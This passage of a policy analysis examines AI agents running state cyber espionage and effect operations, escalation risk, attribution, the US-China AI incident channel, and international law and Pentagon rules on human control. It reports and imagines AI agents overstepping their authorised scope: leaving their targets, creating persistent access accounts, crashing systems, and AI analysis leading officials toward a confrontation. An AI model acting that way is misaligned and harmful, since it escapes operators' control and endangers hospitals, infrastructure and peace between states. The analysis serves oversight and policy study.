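The trilemma could still hold even if agents improved speed, intensity and control. If preparing the blackout took six months instead of 18, A would still have to choose between a quick attack and a severe one, but it could prepare three severe attacks in the time it now needs for one. Maschmeyer's theory explains why attackers face trade-offs, but it does not imply a permanent limit on what they can do.

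Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer ignored several key factors when he judged cyber operations to be of limited use. In reply, Maschmeyer (2022) accepted that states can use them in many contexts, but maintained that they tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. This is a serious problem for the labour argument, because a state would most want thousands of extra operators in a crisis, when it has the least time to prepare.

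Maschmeyer tested his theory on five major Russian operations against Ukraine, and in the Modern War Institute's *The Myth of Cyberwar and the Realities of Subversion* he concludes that the strategic value of such operations will be modest. This work predates the AI agents of 2025, and his study covers only effect operations. Spying needs secrecy too, but a spy who copies a draft contract doesn't have to produce a large effect on a particular day. The trilemma is therefore a weaker reason to doubt a large expansion of espionage.

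### Limits that more operators would not remove

Some targets are out of reach no matter how many AI agents a state uses. If B's negotiators keep their lowest price on paper, or on a computer that never connects to a network, A needs a person in the building to learn it.

More operations also mean more chances of a diplomatic dispute. Suppose one operation in 20 becomes public and causes a dispute that A can attribute only to its own agents. A service running ten operations a year would face such a dispute every other year, while one running 200 would face ten a year. A's foreign ministry might well ask for the operations to stop long before the service ran out of operators.

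Attacks on physical systems require knowledge that may not be written down, such as how an old turbine behaves when a valve sticks. Models may do better here than expected. Anthropic reports that attackers using AI can understand and exploit even obscure configurations, and a model has completed an attack on simulated industrial controls. But Anthropic's evidence about obscure systems comes mainly from criminals who wanted data and did not have to predict how physical equipment would behave.

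Finally, someone has to use the intelligence that spies collect. Bateman found that Russian artillery seemed to find its targets through drones and other sources rather than hacking, and that Russia's key decisions did not seem to follow from careful intelligence work. He warns that countries may collect more than they can interpret. Some of them would gain more from better analysts or less corruption than from better hacking.

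This limit greatly reduces what agents can add. Suppose each of A's espionage operations takes ten weeks of work, six by operators and four by the people who choose targets, give approvals and read the results. If agents did 90 percent of the operators' work, an operation would take 4.6 weeks, and A could run only about twice as many. Even if agents did all of it, A could run at most two and a half times as many.

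Models can also help with the reading. Just Security describes implants that would sort files on the victim's computer and send back only the most valuable. If models also took over half the work in the other four weeks, A could run nearly four times as many operations as before, but the minister who receives the reports would have no more time to read them.

### Defenders with the same models

B can use agents too. Google uses an agent called Big Sleep to find software flaws and another called CodeMender to fix them. Google says it discovered an exploit that an attacker planned to use widely, and that it may have prevented the attack. The doubling of disclosed flaws in 2026 is probably partly good news, because defenders who find a flaw first can fix it before anyone attacks it.

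The danger comes after a flaw is announced and before a customer installs the fix. Hacktron's AI research agent found a serious flaw in remote-access software made by BeyondTrust. Help Net Security reports that one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups within a week. Some flaws that defenders find with AI are therefore also useful to attackers. Half of the flaws that Google identified as probably AI-discovered would let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 percent of the others. This difference may exist because researchers are pointing their agents at more important software.

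States were getting faster before they began delegating operations to AI. Google found that Chinese espionage groups had become better at developing exploits quickly and sharing them with one another. Mishcon de Reya cites Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which found that attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 31 percent of breaches, up from 20 percent a year earlier.

If A can exploit a new flaw in four days, B's energy ministry is safe from that flaw as long as it installs fixes within three. B's law firm, which takes 60 days, is exposed for 56 of them. Better tools for finding flaws make the ministry safer but could make the law firm less safe. The effect depends on how quickly each organisation installs fixes, which may be why experts find it hard to say whether AI favours attack or defence. A will look for the slowest organisation that has what it wants.

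Small organisations may also struggle with defensive AI. Just Security points out that regional utilities, hospitals and volunteers who maintain free software already have difficulty following current good practice. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of flaws after people flooded them with poor ones written by AI. Just Security expects autonomous agents to make attackers much more productive, but considers it unclear how they will change the balance between attack and defence.

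### A leading power, a middle power and a proxy group

A leading power already has thousands of skilled people, a stock of undisclosed software flaws and its own network of servers. AI agents would let it watch more targets at once, including many that are not now worth an operator's time. But labour is probably not its main constraint, if the War on the Rocks article is right about the United States. It may also have more to lose, because its companies and public services offer so many targets.

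A middle power would probably gain more relative to what it could do before. Suppose a leading power has 2,000 operators and a middle power has 50, and AI agents make each operator ten times as productive. The ratio is still 40 to one, but the middle power now has the equivalent of 500 operators, which may be enough to spy on every ministry in its region, something it could not do before. The leading power would use its extra capacity on targets it previously considered too minor.

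Middle powers could already buy part of this ability. Of the 42 zero-days exploited in 2025 that Google attributed, companies selling surveillance tools definitely or probably used 18 and state espionage groups definitely or probably used 15, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). The states included the United Arab Emirates as well as China and Russia. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes these companies as trying to sell advanced hacking tools to governments beyond the few with large intelligence agencies. The companies sell a way into a target, and an AI agent could then do much of the work that would otherwise require staff, so a small intelligence service with both could be quite capable.

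Proxy groups, criminals or activists who work for a state at arm's length, may gain the most reach from AI agents because they often have few people and can tolerate noisy attacks and public blame. Russia could have used such groups more in Ukraine, and agents would reduce the training they need from a sponsor. Agents would also make the groups less dependent on their sponsor, which might then find it harder to call off an attack.

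| | What agents would add | What would still limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Leading power | Surveillance of many more minor targets | Slow authorisation, analysts' time, its own exposure to attack |
| Middle power | Enough operators for regional espionage | Few secret flaws, small analytical staff, often no advanced model of its own |
| Proxy group | Many attacks by very few people | Poor stealth, weak direction, little use for intelligence without a sponsor |

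A middle power that depends on a foreign company's model can lose it suddenly, and an open-weight model would be weaker. Agents seem likely to narrow the gap between states in spying on ordinary, poorly protected organisations. They would narrow it less in spying on well-guarded ministries and military systems, where access and patience matter more than the number of operators.

### Espionage and effect operations

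The attributed state cases in which a model made decisions during an intrusion, such as LAMEHUG and the two campaigns run partly through Claude, were espionage. Hardly any public evidence shows a state letting a model direct an effect operation. FDD's *Russian Cyber Threat Group Uses AI-Guided Malware* (2025), a brief from an American think tank, says that the AI in LAMEHUG instructs malware how to "disrupt, destroy, or steal information". But Ukraine's description of the program covers only gathering and stealing information, and the brief later says that APT28 appears to have used it for espionage. The brief's warning about destructive attacks concerns what similar malware could do.

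Just Security cites recent military operations in Iran and Venezuela as examples of cyber operations supporting armed force, but it does not report that an AI model directed the cyber part of either.

States have good reasons to delegate espionage to AI before they delegate attacks. A state can quietly abandon an espionage operation that goes wrong, but it cannot undo a blackout. An attack that supports troops also has to happen at a set time, and commanders will not want an agent that may change its route and finish days late.

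Labour also limits the two kinds of effect operation differently. Crude destruction needs few people, and NotPetya achieved it without a language model. A precise attack on a power station needs a few people with very specialised knowledge. Agents might help most with campaigns in between, in which a state disrupts many poorly defended companies and public offices week after week and replaces its tools as defenders catch up. Russia could not sustain roughly this kind of campaign in 2022. It would have added little to the damage from missiles in Ukraine, but a similar campaign could be the worst event of the year for a country at peace.

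## Whether AI-run operations make conflict between states more likely to escalate

Writers on AI and hacking use "escalation" in two ways. Some mean that attackers can now do more, as when AI agents copied login tokens from over 40 organisations in a day and a half. Others use it as it is used in the study of conflict, to mean a rise in the intensity or scope of conflict between states, which depends on how governments respond. A new method of attack can make hackers far more capable without leading any government to take diplomatic or military action.

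Dotterrer and colleagues discuss "escalation risks" almost entirely in terms of attackers' capabilities. They worry that agents will increase the volume and impact of attacks and let less skilled people carry them out. Those are good reasons to improve defences, but they don't show that governments will respond more forcefully.

That prediction depends on delegated operations becoming more numerous, some of them exceeding their scope, a victim misjudging who acted or why, and the victim's leaders responding with more force than they otherwise would have. Escalation can also happen without an operation exceeding its scope, because a victim can misread one that did exactly what the government behind it ordered.

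### More operations, more accidents

Suppose each of country A's operations has a one in a thousand chance of a serious unintended effect, such as shutting down a hospital, and that one such accident does not change the chance of another. The figure is invented, since nobody has measured the real one. The chance of at least one accident in 100 operations is then 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10 percent. With 10,000 operations, A should expect around ten accidents, and the chance of having none is about one in 22,000.

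If A replaced its operators with agents but analysts and officials still spent some time on each operation, as in the earlier estimate, it might run 400 operations instead of 100. That would raise its chance of a serious accident to about 33 percent. To run 10,000, A would also have to give up most of the human review, which would probably make each operation more dangerous.

The real risk could be much higher or lower than one in a thousand. For instance, the UK AI Security Institute found no resulting harm when agents went out of scope in its tests.

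Even if better testing made each operation ten times safer, 10,000 operations would still have a 63 percent chance of at least one serious accident. To run 100 times as many operations at the same overall risk, A would need to make each one 100 times safer, with an accident rate of one in 100,000. A would need about 300,000 realistic tests without an accident to be 95 percent confident that the rate was no higher than that.

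### Errors that copies of a model share

This arithmetic assumes that accidents are independent, which is more plausible for people than for AI agents. If a tired operator misread a table, a colleague would probably still read it correctly, but a thousand copies of the same model might all misread it in the same way.

Suppose there is a one in a hundred chance that A's model has a hidden flaw, such as treating every computer that a contractor manages as part of the target. If it has the flaw, one operation in ten causes a serious accident, and otherwise none does. The average risk per operation is still one in a thousand, but all the accidents occur in the unlikely case that the model is flawed.

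| Number of operations | Chance of at least one accident, independent errors | The same, with each operation ten times safer | Chance of at least one accident, shared flaw | Expected accidents if the flaw exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1% | 1% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 1% | 100 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 1% | 1,000 |

A shared flaw makes a year without accidents much more likely, but it also makes a disastrous year possible. This pattern is probably worse for escalation than separate accidents would be. B's government might accept that one hospital failed by accident, but if 1,000 organisations failed in the same week, it could reasonably think that a war had started.

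Shared flaws are easier to find in testing. A flaw that causes an accident in one operation in ten has about a 96 percent chance of causing one within 30 rehearsals, and correcting it would make every copy safer. State A could also start its operations in small batches and halt all of them after the first accident. But rehearsals reveal a flaw only if they include whatever triggers it, and State A's programmers may not know what that is.

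If A used models from several developers, its agents would be less likely to all fail at once. A would be more likely to have some accidents but less likely to have very many, provided that the models did not share the same weakness.

### Spying that looks like preparation for war

A victim's reaction depends partly on what it thinks the intruder was doing. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), the political scientist Ben Buchanan applies the security dilemma, an older idea about armies, to hacking. The dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another state feel less safe, leaving both more threatened than before.

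Buchanan's argument starts with the time it takes to break into a network. A state that might need to disrupt an enemy's systems in a war has to break in well before the war starts. States also break into foreign networks for defense, for example to learn about attacks others are planning. A government that discovers an intruder cannot easily tell whether the intruder is there to attack or defend, and caution may lead it to assume the worst. It might then break into more of its rival's networks, and the rival might make the same assumption.

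Agents could worsen this dilemma even if A's intentions stayed the same. Current agents tend to be noisy, so B would probably discover more of A's intrusions. Agents also take steps that help with both spying and sabotage. B would be much more alarmed to find an account for regaining access, like the one Claude created for GTG-1002, at its electricity-grid operator than at a law firm.

An agent's purpose may also be harder to work out. If state A asks its agent how state B would cope with a gas shortage, the agent might map the controls of B's power stations because some of the information it needs is there. B's investigators would try to work out why someone ordered this, when perhaps nobody did. A's officials could truthfully say they never chose the power stations as a target, but B would have little reason to believe them.

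### Working out who was responsible

B may also blame the wrong attacker. Investigators have sometimes treated sophisticated methods as a sign of a state, because few others had the skill to use them. If Anthropic is right that AI has closed much of the gap between states and individuals, that clue is much weaker. A student with a good model could carry out a skilled attack, and a noisy attack using a free tool could be the work of an intelligence service. Criminals and suspected Chinese state groups have both used ARTEX.

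The claim that sophistication no longer helps identify attackers is plausible, but investigators had other evidence in the main cases. Anthropic, for example, linked GTG-1002 to China partly because of the group's working hours and its overlaps with earlier operations. Agents could remove some such clues too, since they can work through the night and write code comments in any language the attacker chooses.

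Other evidence would remain, such as payments for servers, intercepted conversations and reports from human spies. Hosted models also create new evidence, because the provider may have records of the attacker's requests. Attribution might therefore be slower but still possible. The delay would matter much more if B had only hours to investigate than if it had months.

### Why governments rarely answer hacking with force

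Even if B misjudges A's intentions, its leaders still have to decide to use force. Kreps and Schneider (2019) studied public support for that decision in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains*. In their survey experiment, Americans read about hypothetical attacks on the United States. The researchers varied the means of attack (cyber, conventional or nuclear) to compare reactions to attacks with similar effects.

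In an experiment by Kreps and Schneider, people were less willing to support retaliation with force after a cyberattack than after a physical attack, even when they thought the damage was comparable. The means of attack seemed to create a barrier to escalation, which Kreps and Schneider call a firebreak. An experiment can separate the effect of the means from the effect of the damage. Historical cases can't, because real cyberattacks have usually done much less harm than bombs. But the participants were members of the public responding to a fictional scenario, not leaders consulting military advisers.

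Borghard and Lonergan (2019) reached a similar conclusion by a different route. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* is a theoretical argument about what leaders can do with these operations, and it gives four reasons to expect restraint:

- the means for a retaliatory cyberattack may not be ready when leaders want it
- its effects are uncertain and often limited
- using it involves trade-offs, such as losing access that was providing intelligence
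- most cyberattacks do too little harm to make a military response worthwhile

A military response to hacking is still possible. In May 2019 the Israeli military said it had bombed a building in Gaza that Hamas hackers were using. But the two sides were already exchanging fire, so the case is weak evidence about whether hacking alone could start a conflict.

The record of restraint is a good reason to doubt that more accidents would soon lead to war. Suppose state A's agents cause ten serious accidents a year, state B misjudges two of them, and B's leaders answer one misjudged accident in 50 with greater force. There would be one escalation every 25 years. If the leaders responded that way to one in five, there would be one every two and a half years. Leaders' restraint, which can't be measured on a test range, affects the result as much as the agents' error rate.

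### Whether the record applies to agents

Both studies predate AI agents that could run an intrusion, so their findings may not fully apply to such agents. Agents weaken some of Borghard and Lonergan's reasons more than others. A state that keeps agents in many foreign networks is more likely to have a retaliatory attack ready. It also loses less by using that attack if agents can quickly find another way in.

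AI agents might make the effects of an operation harder to predict, since an agent can choose a route that nobody expected. A cautious leader would see this as a reason not to use an agent. A single attack may do only limited damage, but a campaign against every bank or hospital in a country could be serious enough to change what its leaders consider worthwhile.

The public's reaction is hard to predict. People might be calmer if they heard that an AI had attacked a hospital by mistake, or they might be angrier that a government had released it. Researchers could test this fairly easily by repeating the survey experiment and telling some participants that an AI agent had chosen the target.

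Just Security says that cyber operations have rarely escalated partly because people could abort them. If that is the main reason, past operations are a poor guide to agents that run without an operator. But NotPetya, which nobody could recall after its release, led to indictments rather than a war, so states seem to have exercised restraint even when the attacker had lost control. Just Security says that highly autonomous agents are unlikely to change states' basic calculation about escalation, although it raises concerns about how such agents might fail.

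The evidence therefore suggests that the record will mostly hold in peacetime. It is a weaker guide to a military crisis, because few crises have occurred in which a cyber accident might have mattered, and none of them is publicly known to have involved an AI agent.

### A discovery in peacetime

In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says there is still a lack of concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. The gas dispute between A and B offers two hypothetical ones.

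In the peacetime case, A's agent is looking for the draft contract when it finds a contractor's password that also works at B's electricity-grid operator. It creates an account there and restarts a server to install its tools. The restart interrupts a control program, and 3,000 homes lose power for an hour. B's investigators find the account two days later.

They first suspect that A was practising for a blackout during the last week of the talks. But they have time to ask the contractor for its records, look for the same intruder elsewhere and request help from an ally. At the law firm they find that the intruder searched for drafts of the gas contract, which suggests spying.

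Even if they never find this out, B's leaders have many responses short of force. They can publish the evidence, expel diplomats, impose sanctions or walk out of the talks, and they lose little by waiting another week. The crisis therefore probably ends before either side uses force. It is more likely that B escalates slowly, by sending its own agents into A's electricity grid so that it can retaliate next time. Both sides would then be in a worse position to judge the next accident.

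If people died, or if several similar failures happened on the same day, B's leaders would find restraint harder and might feel pressure to act before the investigation ended.

### A crisis with six hours to decide

Now suppose the gas dispute has become a military crisis. Both armies have moved towards the border, and B's intelligence service thinks A could launch missiles in six hours. A's agents are still inside B's networks because officials approved them months earlier to track troop movements. One agent encounters security software on a military network, changes its method and crashes a router. The crash takes down a part of the network that happens to carry some of B's missile warnings.

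B's commanders know that an enemy might try to blind them before an attack. A full investigation would take weeks, and if they wait and are wrong, they could lose missiles on the ground. The agent's behaviour is about the same as in peacetime, but assuming that it was an accident is now much more dangerous.

A may not be able to convince B that the failure was not an attack. If the agent's log records only that it "restored access", A's officials might not know that their agent caused the failure. If they do know and phone B, they will give an explanation that a real attacker would also give. They could make it more believable by telling B where all their agents are, so that B could remove them, but A would then lose its view of B's army when it most wants it.

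Just Security describes a similar danger, in which one state mistakes an operation for an attack on its nuclear command systems before anyone can explain it. It treats this as unlikely but very serious, and adds that the agents' speed could make such a crisis harder to contain.

A large wargame gives some reason to think B would not rush to use nuclear weapons. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer had 580 players manage a crisis and varied the cyber weaknesses in nuclear command systems. Players who feared that their own systems were vulnerable did not show an immediate urge to strike first, but vulnerability encouraged some players to delegate launch authority in advance or automate it. The researchers saw more danger in players who were overconfident about their ability to hack the other side's systems and therefore planned more aggressive attacks.

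If this carries over to real governments, A's agents could be most dangerous when they seem to work well, because A's leaders might believe they could disable B's missiles and take a risk they would otherwise avoid. But wargame players do not face real deaths, and this game did not test agents that exceeded their scope.

AI can also mislead the people who receive a warning. Liao told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on what machines recommend. American forces may already have done something similar. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites a CNN report that an AI chatbot wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. American forces prepared to board the ship, until a senior analyst reread the chatbot's finding and rejected it.

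This account is second-hand, its dates for the episode conflict, and it concerns intelligence analysis rather than hacking. If it is accurate, one person prevented a confrontation between two nuclear powers because they had enough time to reread a page.

### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China have started to set up a way to talk about such incidents, after earlier attempts went badly. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that at a 2024 meeting in Switzerland, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. The two countries still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

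By May 2026, officials were again discussing an emergency channel, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the US and Chinese governments. CNN did not publish the cargo-ship story until September, which makes Huxiu's suggestion that the story prompted the channel less convincing. The two governments also held an AI dialogue that month, the first under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

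The United States and China announced the channel at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes it as a way to communicate about AI-related incidents, alongside a continuing dialogue about risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses Donald Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither passage defines an incident.

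In mid-November the channel was still mostly a plan, and there is no public sign yet that it has begun operating. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China "are establishing" it so that either could promptly warn the other about a serious incident, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site udn, reported that both sides had confirmed the next dialogue for 27 November.

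Experts have suggested what the planned US-China AI incident channel might cover. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, proposes an alert when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that closes a hospital.

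Triolo's threshold would produce many more calls than Chan's. A would have to report its agent's first login to the hospital under Triolo's threshold, but under Chan's it would report only after the hospital had closed, when B or D would probably already know. Triolo also points out that governments can't warn each other about incidents they don't know of, so each would first have to make its own AI companies report them.

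The channel seems better suited to a company's accident than to a secret state operation. If an AI developer's test agent escapes and enters a Chinese network, Washington can warn Beijing without admitting to much. If the agent belongs to an American intelligence agency, the warning reveals an espionage operation and perhaps its method. Washington might decide that silence is safer, especially if it thinks Beijing will not notice.

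Secrecy matters less in a crisis, because preventing a war is more important than protecting most intelligence sources. But the officials who answer the phone must be able to reach military commanders quickly. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should go to both countries' leaders. So far, Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng have led the AI dialogue through the trade talks, according to udn.

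The US and Chinese militaries hold separate talks on different risks. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters. The two sides are also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but progress has been slow, partly because American officials disagree among themselves. Without a procedure connecting the two sets of talks, each group could wait for the other to deal with an AI agent's intrusion into a military network.

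### Promises and precautions

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had reached another understanding, that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reports that this was not in any of the written statements from the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* adds that China's account includes keeping AI under human control but no specific military limits.

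Even if both leaders meant what Bessent said, the promise would probably not cover A's agents. An intelligence service could argue that copying files is neither military nor major. A could also say that a human was involved because an official approved the launch months earlier. The promise would do more to prevent escalation if it specified who must review an operation again when a crisis begins.

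Just Security recommends that states pledge not to use highly autonomous agents against nuclear command, control and communications. This is narrower than a complete ban on such agents, which it considers unlikely to succeed because cyber arms control has made little progress and states have strong reasons to want the agents. The 2024 understanding between the United States and China concerns AI in their own nuclear command systems, so it doesn't stop either country from sending an agent into the other's systems.

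A pledge would help more against deliberate attacks than against accidents. B's missile warnings might travel over an ordinary military network, and A might not know this until its agent had broken something. A could keep its agents out of every network that might carry nuclear communications, but it would lose a lot of useful intelligence. States may be unwilling to give that up to avoid a danger they consider remote.

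State A can take some precautions without state B's agreement. It could stop every agent in B's military networks when a crisis begins, then let a commander restart only those gathering intelligence worth the risk. A would lose some information at a bad time, but if B's warning network failed during the crisis, A's officials would be much more likely to know whether they had caused it.

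## Law and government policy on human control of cyber operations

No treaty requires a person to approve what a cyber agent does. International law mostly covers which state is responsible for an agent's actions and whether those actions were unlawful. Governments set their own rules on who must approve an operation, through national law and policy, and keep many of those rules secret.

### An agent outside its scope

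In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed a set of articles on when a state is responsible for wrongdoing. The articles aren't a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as a statement of rules that bind every state. Under them, a state is responsible if conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Three of the articles on attribution matter most here:

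- Article 4 attributes to a state whatever its organs do, and an intelligence service is an organ
- Article 7 keeps that attribution in place when an official, acting as one, exceeds their authority or disobeys instructions
- Article 8 covers people outside the government who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control

Suppose country A's agent enters the hospital in country D, although A's order covers only B's energy ministry and its law firm. If an operator had typed the logins by hand, A would be responsible under Article 7 even though the operator had exceeded the order. Article 7 doesn't literally apply to the agent, because software is neither an organ nor an official. A is probably responsible anyway, both because its intelligence service launched the agent, which was the act of a state organ under Article 4, and because it would be odd to hold A responsible for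 an operator who exceeded orders but not for its own program.

The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Tallinn, was studying autonomous cyber systems before language models could run an intrusion. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja, Naagel and Väljataga, 2019) treats autonomy as the ability to perform a task without real-time interaction with a human operator. This definition covers both Stuxnet and an AI agent, so it doesn't distinguish programs that follow fixed rules from programs that make choices delegated to them. The distinction hardly matters for attribution, since A's service launched the program in both cases.

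State A might plead that nobody could have foreseen the harm to the hospital. Article 23 excuses a state when an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to comply with an obligation, but not if the state had assumed the risk of that event. A service that launches an agent knowing that agents sometimes leave their scope has probably assumed that risk. Few governments could claim to be surprised by such behavior after the UK AI Security Institute published its test results.

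Besides proving attribution, D must show that the login breached an obligation. The best-known guide is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which independent experts wrote at the NATO centre's invitation but is not NATO policy. The experts agreed that a cyber operation can violate another state's sovereignty by causing physical damage there. They could not agree on whether an operation that does no damage and leaves every system working can also violate it. They concluded that peacetime espionage is not unlawful in itself, although the way a state carries it out may be.

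Governments disagree about whether breaking into another state's computer systems violates its sovereignty. In 2018 Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said he was not persuaded that international law contains a specific rule on sovereignty in cyberspace beyond the ban on intervention. France took the view in 2019 that any unauthorised penetration of its systems may be a breach of sovereignty. The African Union went further in 2024 and rejected any minimum level of harm for a breach. An AI agent's unauthorised login to a foreign hospital's network could therefore be lawful on the British view and unlawful on the African Union's.

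D has a stronger claim if surgery stops, and so does B if the agent cuts power to 3,000 homes by restarting a server. B could probably not call the power cut an unlawful intervention, though. The rule against intervention forbids coercing another state in matters it is free to decide, and most of the Tallinn experts thought a breach required intent. A violation of sovereignty is usually thought not to require intent, so an accident can still be unlawful.

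A state that commits a wrongful act must end it if it is still going on, and must repair the damage. A state that can't stop its own AI agent can't meet the first duty, so the law applies more directly to recalling an agent than to approving its use.

### Contractors and proxy groups

Article 8 makes responsibility harder to establish when a state works through others. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States was not responsible for everything the Contra rebels did in Nicaragua, even though it had financed, trained and equipped them. Responsibility would have required effective control of the particular operations. By the same reasoning, a government that merely gives an activist group a capable AI agent is probably not responsible for each attack, though supplying the agent might breach another obligation.

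If A tells the group to copy the law firm's files, A is responsible for the copying. If the group's agent then enters the hospital, A's responsibility for that depends, under the Commission's commentary, on whether the conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. Entering the hospital through a shared contractor's password looks incidental, but demanding a ransom from the hospital would not.

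Agents could make control easier to establish when a government hosts its proxy's agent on its own servers, because the government can then watch each action and stop it. Sponsors of armed groups usually have less control than this. Proving that control to an outsider would still require the server's records.

These articles do not cover a private company's accident. When an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, the company's nationality alone did not make the break-in an act of the United States. It would have been one if the government had ordered the operation.

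### When an operation counts as an attack

The law of armed conflict adds rules about human judgement, but it applies only during armed conflict, so it wouldn't govern the gas dispute in peacetime. Its strictest rules also cover only "attacks", which the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines as acts of violence against an adversary. The *Tallinn Manual* counts a cyber operation as an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects.

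Copying files does none of these things, so most espionage stays below the threshold even in a war. Russia and Ukraine were already at war when investigators found LAMEHUG, but a program that collects documents is not an attack in this sense. Pre-positioning is not an attack either, at least until somebody uses the access to cause harm.

The harder cases involve computers that stop working without physical damage. Most of the Tallinn experts counted this as damage if the repair meant replacing physical parts, and some would have gone further. France counts a system's loss of service as damage, even if it is temporary. Israel requires physical damage. Britain considers whether the effects resemble those of a physical attack. If malware wiped a ministry's computers in wartime and technicians could restore them by reinstalling the software, France would probably call it an attack and Israel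 probably would not.

If an operation counts as an attack, the Protocol places duties on "those who plan or decide upon" it. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose means that keep civilian harm low. They must not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

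Suppose A and B are at war, and A wants to cut the power to one of B's air-defence bases. One substation supplies only the base, while another also supplies a hospital. If A's commander launches an agent with the goal "cut power to the base" before anyone knows which substations exist, nobody has weighed the harm to the hospital. The commander could limit the agent to the first substation, or have it wait for approval after it finds a target.

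The most plausible reading of the treaty is that a person must be able to judge an attack beforehand, and can do so early if the agent's options are narrow enough. The treaty does not explicitly require a person to be present when the attack happens. The US military's manual on the law of war similarly places the obligations on people, not weapons. A commander would therefore find it harder to lawfully use an agent with an open-ended goal than a program with fixed rules, like Stuxnet.

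The duty to cancel is harder to apply. If only the agent has seen the patients' records, it is unclear whether it has "become apparent" to anybody that the target is a hospital. The duty would be worthless if a commander could avoid it by not looking. A's safest course is to have the framework halt the agent and alert an officer whenever the agent finds signs of a protected site, though the treaty doesn't describe such a mechanism.

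### What the Pentagon's rules cover

The best-known national policy on human control, the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, does not cover cyber operations in its 2023 version. It requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end it or get the operator's input before continuing. Many autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before development and again before use.

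The first item on the directive's list of exclusions is "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". Its rule about stopping or asking is very similar to the gate that would have kept A's agent out of the hospital, but the Pentagon did not apply the rule to such agents.

Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said that under the directive a human operator had always been "in the loop", which normally means a person must approve an action. The directive's 2023 text requires appropriate judgement, which a person may exercise before launch, and it does not set even that requirement for cyber operations.

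*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Donald Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. Just Security described the update as still pending in late July. If the department has since issued it, the exclusion of cyber agents may have been removed or reworded. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. That argument is about physical strikes, but it would also make the exclusion harder to defend.

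A testing rule from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, fills some of the gap. *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026) took effect on 15 July and applies to code, expressly including AI, that uses decision logic to cause an attack effect. Testers consider factors including collateral damage, command and control, misuse and the risk that someone else could take over the tool. Evaluators must record the conditions in which the tool would fail. This helps a commander decide whether to use an agent, but no provision specifies when a person must approve the agent's actions.

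The instruction also has large gaps for an operation like A's:

- it does not apply to the NSA's signals-intelligence tools
- it normally leaves out activities under Title 50, the part of American law that governs much intelligence work
- it excludes unmodified public software, which might include a downloaded open-weight model, though probably not the code that a unit writes to connect the model to its tools
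- commanders can waive some of the tests in an emergency, and the waiver form lets them request unlimited time

Retesting is a particular problem for agents because a new model version, or one rewritten sentence in an agent's instructions, could change its behaviour considerably. The rule lets each part of the department decide which modifications require a new test.

NSPM-11 covers AI across national security, including intelligence, and requires that AI be controllable. The White House defines this as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to take corrective action. This definition fits a person on the loop, who watches and can intervene, better than a person whose approval the agent must wait for. Commanders and agency heads stay accountable, but the memorandum doesn't list any decisions that they must make themselves. It also orders a classified annex, which may list such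 decisions.

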